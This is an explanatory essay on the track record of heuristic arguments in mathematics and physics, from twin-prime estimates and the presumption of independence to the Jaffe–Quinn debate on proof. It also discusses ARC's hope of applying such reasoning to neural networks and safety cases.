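# How reliable have heuristic arguments been in mathematics and physics?

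## What a heuristic argument is and what counts as its failing

A heuristic argument supports a definite answer to a question in mathematics or physics without proving it. Most of its steps are ordinary deduction, and the gap is usually a single assumption that two parts of the problem are unrelated. Number theorists use such arguments to predict how many primes of a given kind there are, and physicists use them to calculate the behaviour of systems with too many particles to follow one by one. Later proofs have confirmed some of the predictions and refuted others, in one case after mathematicians had trusted the underlying model for about fifty years. Reliability now matters outside these fields too, because some AI safety researchers want to use the same kind of reasoning to predict what neural networks will do.

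### Twin primes and consecutive primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Nobody has proved it, but there is a short argument for it. This argument is the opening example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. The paper's presentation follows the mathematician Terence Tao's *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture* (2012).

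By the prime number theorem, roughly one in every ln N of the numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10,000, that is about one in nine. The heuristic argument treats this frequency as a probability, as if each number were prime or not at random. Ekedahl, in *Prime number heuristics*, glosses "heuristic" at this step as "crazy", since any given number either is prime or is not. The method still works well. Adding up 1/ln n for every n up to 100 million gives 5,762,209 expected primes, and the true number is 5,761,455.

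For a twin pair, both x and x + 2 must be prime. Each has a probability of about 1/ln N, but nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime at once. The heuristic step is to multiply:

P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)²

There should then be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat each pair as an independent random event, the argument gives a probability of 1 to the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many twin primes.

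Summing 1/(ln n)² over the numbers below 100,000 gives an estimate of about 946 twin prime pairs. The actual count is 1,224, according to a table in Casselman's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* The estimate is low but has the right order of magnitude, which is reassuring at first.

The same steps can be repeated for x and x + 1, since none of them depended on the gap being 2. The probabilities and their product are unchanged, so the conclusion is again that there should be about 946 pairs of primes below 100,000 and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. In fact the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Casselman calls multiplying the probabilities "specious reasoning" for this reason, and then repairs it.

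### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues call the multiplying step the presumption of independence. If someone has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but doesn't know how the two are related, the best guess for the probability of both is P(A) × P(B), until somebody notices a relation. The rule also covers quantities. Without information about how X and Y vary together, the average of XY is estimated as the average of X times the average of Y. Their modest defence of the rule is that someone who has to name a number, and has no reason to expect either event to make the other more or less likely, has no better estimate.

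Tao had already stated the rule as a "basic heuristic" and paired it with an "advanced" one, which is to build any obvious correlation into the calculation and presume independence only for what remains. Twin primes have such a correlation. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and the larger primes lowers that chance, but together the known corrections raise the estimate by about 32 per cent, to 1,249 pairs below 100,000. For x and x + 1, the correction for evenness is a factor of zero, because one of the two numbers is always even.

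A valid correction can make a heuristic estimate worse. Somebody who noticed only that x + 2 must be odd would double the estimate from 946 to about 1,890, which is further from the actual count of 1,224. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be possible with any method of heuristic reasoning, however good.

### Chance and defeasibility

The twin-prime estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance, whose effect can be calculated from the model itself. Between 10,000 and 10,100, each candidate pair has a probability of roughly 1/100 of being twin primes, so Christiano and colleagues expect about one twin pair in that range and would not be much surprised to find none, or several. If the pairs were independent random trials with an average of one success in the whole range, there would be none about 37 per cent of the time.

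The other doubt is whether the model is the right one. An argument is defeasible if a new consideration can overturn it even though every calculation in it was correct. The arithmetic in the argument about x and x + 1 is correct, but the argument fails because it leaves out a fact about even numbers, which rechecking the multiplication would not reveal.

It can be hard to tell from the data whether a heuristic gave the wrong average or the count was a matter of luck. The range from 10,000 to 10,100 holds four twin pairs, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If the average were one, four or more would turn up only about 2 per cent of the time. That average was too low, which explains part of the excess. The known corrections raise it to about 1.6, and the probability of four or more to about 7 per cent. The rest may well be luck, but someone who had only the count could not have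 separated the two.

The probability of 1 covers chance alone. Let C stand for the twin prime conjecture, and let M stand for the assumption that the model has left out nothing that matters. Then

P(C) = P(C given M) × P(M) + P(C given not M) × P(not M)

The heuristic argument gives a value of 1 for the first factor, P(C given M). It gives no value for P(M), which is where the argument about x and x + 1 failed. *Goldbach a curious conjecture* (2019), a blog post on another famous problem about primes, calls it "interesting nonsense" to infer that whatever holds with high probability in a random model of the primes (a random set of numbers that stands in for them) is true of the primes themselves. Any estimate of P(M) has to rest on evidence from outside the calculation, and much of that evidence is the track record of arguments of the same type.

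### Proof, counting, simulation and conjecture

A proof has to exclude every relation that could upset the answer, including those nobody has thought of. This is far harder than making a heuristic argument and usually calls for different methods. The heuristic case for infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, takes a few lines. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes lie within 70,000,000 of each other. James Maynard cut this bound to 600, and Polymath, a large online collaboration, cut it to 246, where it stayed for more than a decade. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) then proved a bound of 240. Within days, according to *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (Han, 2026), Su Weijie, a statistician at OpenAI, announced a bound of 186, having found the proof with an internal version of the model GPT-6 Astra. All these results rely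 on sieves, which run into an obstacle called the parity barrier well before the bound reaches 2. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) describes the arithmetic information needed to pass this barrier as well beyond present reach.

Proofs also differ from heuristic arguments in how one checks them. A program that verifies proofs returns one of three verdicts: proved, disproved, or no verdict. Christiano and colleagues propose a counterpart for heuristic arguments, a "heuristic estimator", which would always return a best guess. One valid proof is enough to settle a claim, but any heuristic argument may be overturned, so the estimator would take in a whole set of them. They list six properties that a sensible estimator should have and report that they know of none with all six. A machine can in principle settle a dispute about a proof, but experts have to judge whether a heuristic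 argument has overlooked an "obvious" relation.

Checking many cases is also different from making a heuristic argument. A list of twin primes up to a trillion is evidence that there are infinitely many, but it doesn't explain why there should be. The heuristic argument gives a reason, which would hold even if nobody had ever counted twin primes. The two methods work best together, since checking a table of primes would have been enough to reject the claim about x and x + 1.

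Simulation resembles counting and differs from heuristic argument, as an example from physics in Christiano and colleagues shows. In the example, 15 perfectly elastic balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and the problem is to find the probability that most of them are on the left half after 20 seconds. A simulation would run the motion from thousands of random starts and count the outcomes. The heuristic argument doesn't run the system at all. It treats the position and velocity of each ball as independent of those of the others, so the calculation only has to follow how positions and velocities spread out over time. The positions quickly become uniform, so each ball has almost exactly an even chance of being on either side, and the answer is 50 per cent.

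A bare conjecture is a statement that somebody believes and puts forward, with or without a reason. Historians usually trace the twin prime conjecture to Alphonse de Polignac in 1849. The formula for how many twin prime pairs to expect first appeared in a 1923 paper by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood. So when a conjecture turns out false, it is worth asking whether anyone ever gave a heuristic argument for it.

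### Grades of failure

Heuristic arguments fail to different degrees, and a bare tally of right and wrong would hide most of what is useful in their record.

The plainest failure is a wrong answer: infinitely many consecutive primes where there is one pair.

A milder failure is to get the right form but the wrong constant. The crude twin-prime estimate grows at what appears to be the correct rate but is about a quarter too low. Tao regards this as typical of the basic heuristic, which is qualitatively reasonable but quantitatively inaccurate. The error matters a good deal for estimating how many twin primes there are below a given number, but not for judging whether there are infinitely many.

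An argument can also be right for typical cases and wrong for rare ones. *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc* (Ford, 2020) describes a random set, studied by Harald Cramér in the 1930s, that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n. The set imitates the primes well over long ranges but gives false predictions about how many primes some short intervals contain. Tests on averages will not reveal such errors, because the failing cases are too few to shift the average.

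Failure is hardest to detect when a heuristic argument reaches the right answer for a wrong reason. Christiano and colleagues, for example, sketch a heuristic derivation of the prime number theorem. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p. If these events are independent, the probability that x is prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. Treating this as an equation for the density of primes and solving it gives 1/ln x, which is correct, but the equation is false. Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product is close to 0.56/ln x. For x = 100 the product is 0.12, whereas 1/ln 100 is 0.22. The events are not independent, because a number that is not divisible by any prime up to its square root cannot be divisible by any larger prime except itself. Anyone who trusted the product because of this correct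 result and used it elsewhere would be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

A fair grade has to judge the argument as it stood before anyone knew the answer. The claim about x and x + 1 is easy to repair once somebody has pointed out that one of the two must be even. But the repaired version is a new argument, so the original still counts as a failure even if the new one succeeds.

### Neural networks and safety cases

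A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as text or a picture coded as numbers, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sums. Engineers choose the layout, but the weights come from training, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to them so that the outputs on a large stock of examples improve. The networks behind chatbots have billions of weights or more. Their developers can read every weight and run the network on any input, and still not know what it will do with one that nobody has tried.

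Researchers have proved properties of small networks, for instance that no slight change to a particular picture will alter the label a network gives it. Attempts to do the same for large networks mostly fail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 fragments, far too many to check. A proof therefore has to exploit some regularity in the weights, but training doesn't explain what regularities there are. In many designs, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and an exact analysis may have to split into two cases at every unit. Some of the properties people care about most, such as honesty, also have no agreed mathematical definition. Heuristic arguments require less than proofs do. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with SHA-256, a scrambling function widely used in computer security that is also too tangled to analyse exactly.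 They treat the inputs to each of its operations as independent and get a probability of about 63 per cent that some 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. Proposed estimators for neural networks work through the weights in a similar way.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them, and some AI developers have begun to. A safety case breaks a broad claim ("this model will not cause a serious accident in this role") into narrower ones until each rests on something a reviewer can examine, such as a test result, a monitoring procedure or an explanation of how the model works. If a claim rests on a heuristic argument, how badly that argument is likely to fail matters a great deal. An estimate that is a third too low may still fall within a safety margin. But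 an argument that is sound only for typical requests gives no assurance about rare outputs, and a model that answers a billion requests a day will produce a one-in-a-billion output about once a day.

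## The case for trusting heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument gives a probability on the assumption that its model includes everything relevant, so anyone who trusts the result needs a reason to trust that assumption. This matters to mathematicians in practice because a proof can take years, and they have to judge whether a statement is likely to be true before they try to prove it.

### Pólya's rules

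The mathematician George Pólya wrote down rules for such judgements in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). Mazur states the simplest one in *Is it plausible* (2023): "If (A) implies true things we gain confidence in (A)." If A implies B, discovering that B is true makes A much more credible when B would be very unlikely if A were false, but only a little more credible when B was likely anyway.

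The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements* (2023), derives both rules from Bayes's formula. When A implies B,

P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose A starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true. If B has only a 1 per cent chance of being true when A is false, learning that B is true raises the chance of A to 99 per cent. If B has a 90 per cent chance of being true when A is false, learning that B is true raises the chance of A to about 53 per cent.

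Gowers marks n points on the edge of a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the regions inside. For one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests doubling. But a short argument shows that the count never exceeds n⁴, so it cannot keep doubling. Gowers then gives a 75 per cent chance that the count follows a polynomial. Only one polynomial of degree four or less fits the five known values, and it predicts 31 regions for six points, which is correct. If 31 had a one-in-six chance of turning up even if the count did not follow a polynomial, this result raises the 75 per cent to 18/19, or about 95 per cent. The next prediction, 57 regions for seven points, is also correct and raises it to about 99.5 per cent.

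We can come to trust a random model of the primes in the same way. It predicts roughly how many twin primes there are below any given number. Because it could easily be wrong, each count that matches the prediction is stronger evidence for the model than a bare list of twin primes would be for the twin prime conjecture. However, Bayes's formula only revises probabilities, so it leaves open where the initial ones come from and what they mean when the statement is already either true or false.

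### What a probability can mean here

Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to a million and got 1,006,441. Before checking, he gave this number a 7 per cent chance of being prime, because about 7 per cent of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. It turned out to be prime. The 7 per cent describes the class of numbers that somebody might pick by a procedure with no bearing on whether they are prime. The last five digits of 2^1200 would have been a bad choice, because the result would have been even.

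A famous conjecture doesn't belong to any such obvious class. Gowers proposes that a probability for a conjecture is about whether a certain kind of reason exists, and his main example is π. A number is normal if every string of digits turns up in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence, so that each digit appears a tenth of the time and a string such as 137 one time in a thousand. Mathematicians firmly believe that π is normal, but when Gowers wrote, they could not even rule out that every digit beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

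He argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias. Almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias clear within the first million digits, yet computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without any sign of it.

The first step is an instance of what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. So if there is no reason for π to be biased, π is normal. We don't know whether there is such a reason, but here Gowers does have a class to look at, namely the biases one might imagine in numbers such as π, e and √2. Nobody has found a reason for any of them. "π is almost certainly normal" then means that very few imagined coincidences of this type have an explanation.

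Gowers admits that the second step is less secure. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, and anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would take it for a whole number. Number theory explains why it comes so close, by showing that it is the sum of 640320³, 744 and a series of tiny terms. So a pattern can hold for a long time and then stop. For π to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to start only after trillions of patternless digits, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a proof of that. But someone who didn't know the number theory would have given odds of about a trillion to one against e^(π√163) lying so close to a whole number, a judgement Gowers calls perfectly reasonable, though mistaken.

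Some surprises would need an explanation even though nobody can calculate their odds the way they can for digits. For example, if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check. Because multiplying two primes is easy, there would then have to be an efficient way to recover them from their product. To cover such cases, Gowers widens the rule to a no-miracle principle, that apparent miracles in mathematics also have reasons.

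The same view accounts for the many conjectures that mathematicians believe but cannot prove. Gowers credits the number theorist Don Zagier with observing that many problems are hard because they ask for a proof that what one would expect to happen does happen. There may be no special reason why it happens. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such truths often have no proof. They imagine a complicated function that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no bias or structure. It is almost certain that, for every N above 100, more than 1 per cent of the first N values are 1s. But a proof would need to use some structure in the function, and there is none. If they are right, many true statements can be supported only by heuristic arguments.

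### Natural and artificial statements

The no-coincidence principle cannot apply to every unlikely event. The six digits of π that start at the 20th decimal place are 626433, which had a one-in-a-million chance and needs no explanation, though six zeros there would have needed one. The first thousand digits include a run of six 9s, which Gowers calls surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. For him, a miracle is an event that is both very unlikely and easy to describe.

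The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on the description. Call something "grue" if it is green until 2050 and blue afterwards. Every emerald that anyone has examined is grue as well as green, but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Gowers builds a mathematical version from Ramsey numbers. Join every pair of n points with a line and colour each line red or blue. The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest n for which every colouring contains k points with all the lines between them the same colour. It lies between (√2)^k and 4^k, and most specialists expect it to grow roughly like C^k for some constant C. Gowers offers a rival formula:

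D(k) = (2 + cos(π log₂ k)/10)^k

The base of D(k) drifts between 1.9 and 2.1 forever, more and more slowly. It is 2.1 at k = 1,024 and 1.9 at k = 2,048. If somebody found that R(1024, 1024) was about 2.1^1024, the finding would fit D(k) exactly as well as it fit a constant C of 2.1, but hardly anyone would treat it as evidence for D(k).

Gowers's explanation is that D(k) is "rigid". The 10 and the cosine have nothing to do with coloured lines, and the fewer such outside ingredients a statement has, the more natural it is. He adds that artificial statements can be false without any miracle. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An amended version that makes the powers of 2^1,000,000,000 exceptions would also agree with every computer check so far. But it would be false if even one of those powers were the sum of two primes, as every even number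 above 2 checked so far has been.

This is persuasive about D(k), but it leaves much to trained judgement, and judgements of naturalness shift. In the circle puzzle, doubling looked like the natural rule until someone noticed the n⁴ limit. Gowers concedes that he has no Goodman-proof definition of a miracle, and he offers no justification for his principles, which he finds "rather mysterious". *Extraordinary Types* (2020) describes a view in general philosophy on which only experience can show which facts have explanations and which are brute, the opposite extreme from demanding that everything be explained. The no-coincidence principle can still hold under that view, since Gowers bases it on mathematical experience, but its authority then depends entirely on its track record.

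Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes judging whether a coincidence is outrageous by counting the statements that are equally short to describe, rather than by taste. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possible statements. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck, and none of them would need a reason. A coincidence therefore counts as outrageous only if its probability, multiplied by the number of equally short descriptions, is still far below one. This test is an improvement on asking whether a statement is "natural", although the length of a description still depends on the language it is written in.

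The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to turn the principle into a precise conjecture, in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, networks of logic gates in which different inputs always give different outputs. Some circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits have the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A circuit that behaved randomly would have this property with probability about e^(−2^n), which for n = 5 is already below one in 10 trillion. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a short certificate that a fast program can check, while at least 99 per cent of random circuits have none. Eric Neyman reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments, but structure is easiest to see in small circuits. According to the discussion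 under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC says that a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable.

### Independence, given what is known

Tao's two heuristics turn this outlook into a method of calculation. The basic one is the presumption of independence, and the advanced one presumes independence only after allowing for any known connection. If D is the information that connects A and B, and nobody suspects any further link, then

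P(A and B given D) = P(A given D) × P(B given D)

For twin primes, let D be whether x is odd or even. When x is odd, x and x + 2 each have a probability of about 2/ln N of being prime, and the product is 4/(ln N)². Only half of all numbers are odd, so the overall estimate is 2/(ln N)², twice the crude estimate.

The no-coincidence principle gives a reason to believe the result. If a large correlation remained after all the known ones were included in D, the principle implies that there would be a reason for it, and people who had looked hard would probably have found that reason. This argument is much stronger for twin primes, which mathematicians have studied for generations, than for a problem that people have only just begun to study.

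### ARC's prediction

The same belief leads Christiano and colleagues to a testable prediction that every regularity mathematicians notice will eventually get a heuristic explanation. Mathematicians often notice a regularity before they can explain it, as Chebyshev did in 1853 with the remainders that primes leave when divided by 4. Christiano and colleagues think that most well-studied regularities already have a heuristic explanation, and that a thorough investigation of a new one would very likely find an explanation within months or perhaps years. Proofs can take much longer. An afternoon of playing with numbers can yield a conjecture that is probably true but that decades of work might not settle. They also deny that people have forgotten the failures, because a regularity that nobody could explain would be famous.

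They tie the prediction to a property of heuristic estimators, the programs they hope will one day evaluate such arguments. A statement is heuristically implausible if arguments can push its estimated probability as close to zero as one likes and no further argument can raise it again. An estimator is sound if no true statement is heuristically implausible under it. If twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, for example, there would have to be an argument that made a sound estimator assign that possibility a non-negligible probability. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an estimator that always followed the longest argument would have it. They also don't expect anyone to prove that an interesting estimator is sound, because the proof would have to rule out grand coincidences altogether.

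Their numerical evidence comes from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate from a random sample that they could find a convincing heuristic argument of this probabilistic kind for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90 per cent. Cramér's random model of the primes would justify about 30 per cent, and a similar argument about equations in whole numbers about 6 per cent. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they were judging arguments they hoped to find, and without a formal definition they couldn't measure how often equally convincing arguments exist for false conclusions. The second limitation matters more, because the problems were unsolved and the survey could therefore estimate only how often heuristic arguments are available, not how often they are right.

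### Reasons nobody finds

Even if every coincidence has a reason, people may not find it in time to act on it. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that many decades passed before anyone recognised the heuristic argument behind Chebyshev's observation. Finding explanations may be even harder for neural networks. Part of the search is deciding how much effort to spend on each feature of a model's behaviour, and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes this problem as extremely hard and unsolved.

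Gowers replies that, on average, the greater a coincidence is, the easier it is to explain, so a long and fruitless search for an explanation is evidence that there is none. He is less confident where hidden reasons seem more likely. For example, he is less sure that factoring large numbers is hard than that P differs from NP, because researchers have found unexpectedly fast methods for problems related to factoring. He gave at least a 90 per cent chance to the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the primes stray from their expected density about as little as a random model would suggest. Andrew Odlyzko, who had done some of the largest computer checks of the hypothesis, was agnostic. The function involved settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even enormous calculations may mislead. A proof found with AI in November 2026 showed that the hypothesis is true, as Gowers expected,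 but one correct prediction at 90 per cent confidence is weak evidence for a method.

Christiano and colleagues themselves offer the consistency of strong axiom systems as the best counterexample they know to the no-coincidence principle. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A naive heuristic argument implies that it is inconsistent, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent. If they are right and no heuristic argument explains why, the principle has an exception at the foundations of mathematics.

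Christiano and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the belief that ZFC is consistent. The first is that its axioms describe a way of building larger and larger sets from smaller ones. This makes it plausible that some collection of sets satisfies all the axioms, even though ZFC cannot prove that the process continues far enough. The second is that ZFC can prove any finite selection of its own axioms consistent. An estimator that accepted the existence of a good argument as a reason for belief in itself might be able to extend this result to the whole infinite list of axioms. They think it is too early to say whether either explanation works, because that depends on the details of an estimator that nobody has built yet.

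## The case for requiring proof, and the physicists' reply

Mathematicians can't publish a conclusion as a theorem without a proof, even if they find the heuristic argument for it convincing. In the early 1990s, physicists working on string theory were making striking mathematical claims without proofs, and some senior mathematicians urged their colleagues to follow the example. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn defended the requirement of proof in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993). The next year, fifteen mathematicians and physicists, including Atiyah, replied in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), and the topologist William Thurston replied in a separate essay.

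### Jaffe and Quinn's warning

Jaffe and Quinn divide mathematical work into two stages. People first guess, using intuition and outline arguments, and then correct their guesses by trying to prove them. Proof therefore plays the role in mathematics that experiment plays in physics. It exposes wrong guesses, and the search for it often turns up unexpected facts. String theorists could not test their guesses by experiment, because the energies required were far out of reach, so mathematicians had in effect become their experimenters.

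Neither author objects to guessing itself. Some conjectures have inspired whole fields, and the people who proposed them called them conjectures. Speculation does harm when somebody presents it as established and takes credit for it.

Their most serious example is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied the curves and surfaces that polynomial equations describe. Early members such as Federigo Enriques left gaps in their proofs, but their intuition was so good that nearly everything they claimed was true. From about 1930 standards slipped further, and the school published some false results. It "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation", and as late as 1946 André Weil felt he had to defend his interest in the subject. The historian Jeremy Gray adds that the lack of rigour is plainer now than it was then. At the time, experts wavered over whether certain key results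 were secure.

In several of the other cases, the statement was true and only the proof was missing. Max Dehn's 1910 lemma about discs in three-dimensional spaces had a faulty proof, and a sound one came only in 1957. Andrei Kolmogorov announced in 1954 that many regular motions, like those of planets on steady orbits, survive a small disturbance. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser published complete proofs in 1959 and 1962. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced that phase transitions occur in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues waited two years for the details, then proved it themselves, after which Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement. These cases are evidence that good mathematicians tend to guess correctly, but they also show the harm to everyone else of not knowing which claims to rely on.

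Jaffe and Quinn argue that speculation drifts into error when nobody corrects it, and that other researchers hesitate to build on results they can't trust. They add that students copy the style without the training that made it work for their elders. Research in an area can also stop, because whoever claims a theorem early takes the credit and leaves little reward for the hard work of proving it later.

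They propose labelling speculative work honestly, using "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". The title should include a warning word, so that citations also carry the warning. They would also give a major share of the credit to whoever supplies the proof.

Gray objected that labels would not have helped in the cautionary tales. As far as he knew, the mathematicians involved had all done their best to publish correct statements, and an author who believes he has a proof won't label it a conjecture. The physicist Albert Schwarz thought the labels too coarse. In 1987 he had conjectured that the Jones polynomial, a formula for telling knots apart, could be derived from quantum field theory. A year later Edward Witten gave a detailed heuristic derivation, but the proposed rules would have classed both contributions as conjectures.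 Schwarz wanted separate labels for a proof with gaps that can be filled without new ideas, a heuristic proof that nobody can make rigorous by the same methods, and a guess from examples or analogy. His scheme is more useful for judging reliability, since those claims don't deserve equal trust.

### What proof is for

Michael Atiyah, a geometer who had encouraged the exchange with physics, agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments. But he thought Jaffe and Quinn's attitude would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He placed the physicists' formulas in the tradition of Leonhard Euler, who had found correct results by manipulating series whose sums grow without limit, and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had found many by insight alone. Mathematicians had by then proved many of the important formulas by other methods, and he took this as added support for the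 heuristic arguments behind them.

This applies Pólya's rule to a method instead of a statement. A bad method would have been unlikely to produce correct formulas as specific as these, so they are evidence for the method. But the strength of that evidence also depends on how many predictions failed, and Atiyah's list contains only successes.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston questioned what the debate was about, writing that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding and that theorems are only part of that. Jaffe and Quinn had cited him as a cautionary example, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that later readers often forget he was defending his own work. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a long computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map, people objected even though few doubted the result. Thurston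 thought they wanted to understand why it was true.

He also described how mathematicians come to trust a result. As a graduate student, he noticed that experts relied on facts that might have no written source, and knew that some published theorems were false. When he asked about a doubtful point, somebody could usually supply a proof or name a person who could. He thought people were good at sensing where an argument is weak, though poor at checking every formal step. In his view, the reliability of mathematics comes mainly from "mathematicians thinking carefully and critically about mathematical ideas". He wanted authors to write proofs so clearly that any weakness would be easy to spot, and was not asking for a lower standard of proof.

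Two episodes from Thurston's career are relevant to the warning about dead areas. Early on, he published proofs of major theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers). Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, partly because his papers were hard to learn from and partly because they thought he would take all the credit. So people can leave a field even when its theorems have been proved. Later he conjectured that every three-dimensional space can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and proved this for a large class of spaces. This time he concentrated on teaching his way of thinking, sending notes to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish the proof. Jaffe and Quinn called the unpublished proof a roadblock, but Thurston saw a thriving field in which others had found their own proofs. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003.

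In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston's informal channels serve people like Thurston, while most mathematicians, and everyone in later generations, depend on the written record. They also used one of his own examples against him, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed on the strength of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. In December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof the following year, so the experts were right about the theorem, but their early confidence in the proof had been no substitute for checking it.

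Computers have since changed part of this dispute. Thurston thought fully formal proofs were out of reach for the time being, and Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argued that such proofs could not add to anyone's confidence while they were too long to write out. Pelc conceded that much more confidence would be justified if a simple program checked every new theorem against an archive of earlier ones. Proof-checking programs and their shared libraries now work much like this for a growing part of mathematics. They can show whether a theorem follows from the axioms without giving anyone the understanding that Thurston wanted.

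### Trust within a tested range

Many physicists trust an unproved method when its predictions agree with observation, but only within the range where people have tested it. They think both sides ask for the wrong kind of support. The mathematician Morris Hirsch describes how scientists write with this attitude. They assume that a series converges, or that some random variables are independent (the presumption of independence), so they can continue, and they rely on experiments to test the result.

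*Can mathematicians solve problems in physics?* (2020), a physicist's blog post, says bluntly that mathematicians try to prove the ergodic theorem, while physicists don't need to because they know it must be true. In the sense physicists need, the theorem is roughly the claim that a system left alone passes evenly through all the states its energy allows, so an average over time equals an average over states. The post justifies skipping the proof by saying that physics has always started from observation and put it into mathematical form afterwards.

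Kolmogorov's theorem shows why it matters where a heuristic has been tested. The regular motions that survive a small disturbance stay in a small part of the available states forever, so the ergodic claim is false for some systems. Averaging over states works very well for ordinary gases, but it could give badly wrong results for a few planets circling a star, and no amount of data on gases would reveal this.

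Physicists also limit how they use a doubtful tool. Paul Dirac's delta function, written δ(x), is zero everywhere except at x = 0, yet the area under it is 1. No ordinary function behaves like this. Dirac used it through the rule

∫ f(x) δ(x) dx = f(0)

which picks out the value of f at zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Theory and Mathematical Rigor*, he gave two reasons for not worrying. No contradiction arises if δ appears only under an integral sign and nobody asks for its value at a point. And anyone who dislikes it can replace it with well-defined expressions, at the price of a more cumbersome argument. Laurent Schwartz later built a rigorous theory of such objects.

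Davey (2001), in *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary In Physics?*, defends this practice in general terms, arguing that physicists may use concepts they cannot define rigorously if they restrict the arguments in which those concepts appear, so that they can ignore calculations that might lead to contradictions. One objection is that people will draw up the restrictions after seeing which calculations fail. Davey replies that the restrictions need not be ad hoc, and that physicists can sometimes justify them by asking how mathematics applies to the physical world. Landsman (2025), in *Rigour from rules*, argues that rigour itself comes from rules, including definitions that govern how a concept may be used, which would mean that Dirac was already some way towards rigour.

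Jaffe and Quinn said that their rules were for people who want their work to count as mathematics, and they did not object to physicists doing physics. The physicists' standard is hard to apply to a subject without experiments. James Glimm, a mathematician who had worked with Jaffe, pointed out that data tightly constrain speculation in physics. Mathematicians who wanted to speculate more would need new sources of data, such as computer experiments.

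### Checking cases in number theory

The closest thing to an experiment in number theory is testing a conjecture on one number after another. In 1884 the philosopher Gottlob Frege doubted that such tests were worth much. He reasoned that a law of nature that holds in one place should hold elsewhere under the same conditions, but that numbers, unlike places, are not interchangeable.

Alan Baker built on this in 2007. Every number that anyone can check is small compared with almost all the others, and size affects how numbers behave. Primes and squares, for example, become rarer as numbers get larger. The cases we can check are therefore a biased sample, and Baker concluded that checking them should not raise confidence in a claim about all numbers. Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes has passed every test up to 4 × 10^18, but on this argument those tests alone should not make anyone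 more confident that it is true.

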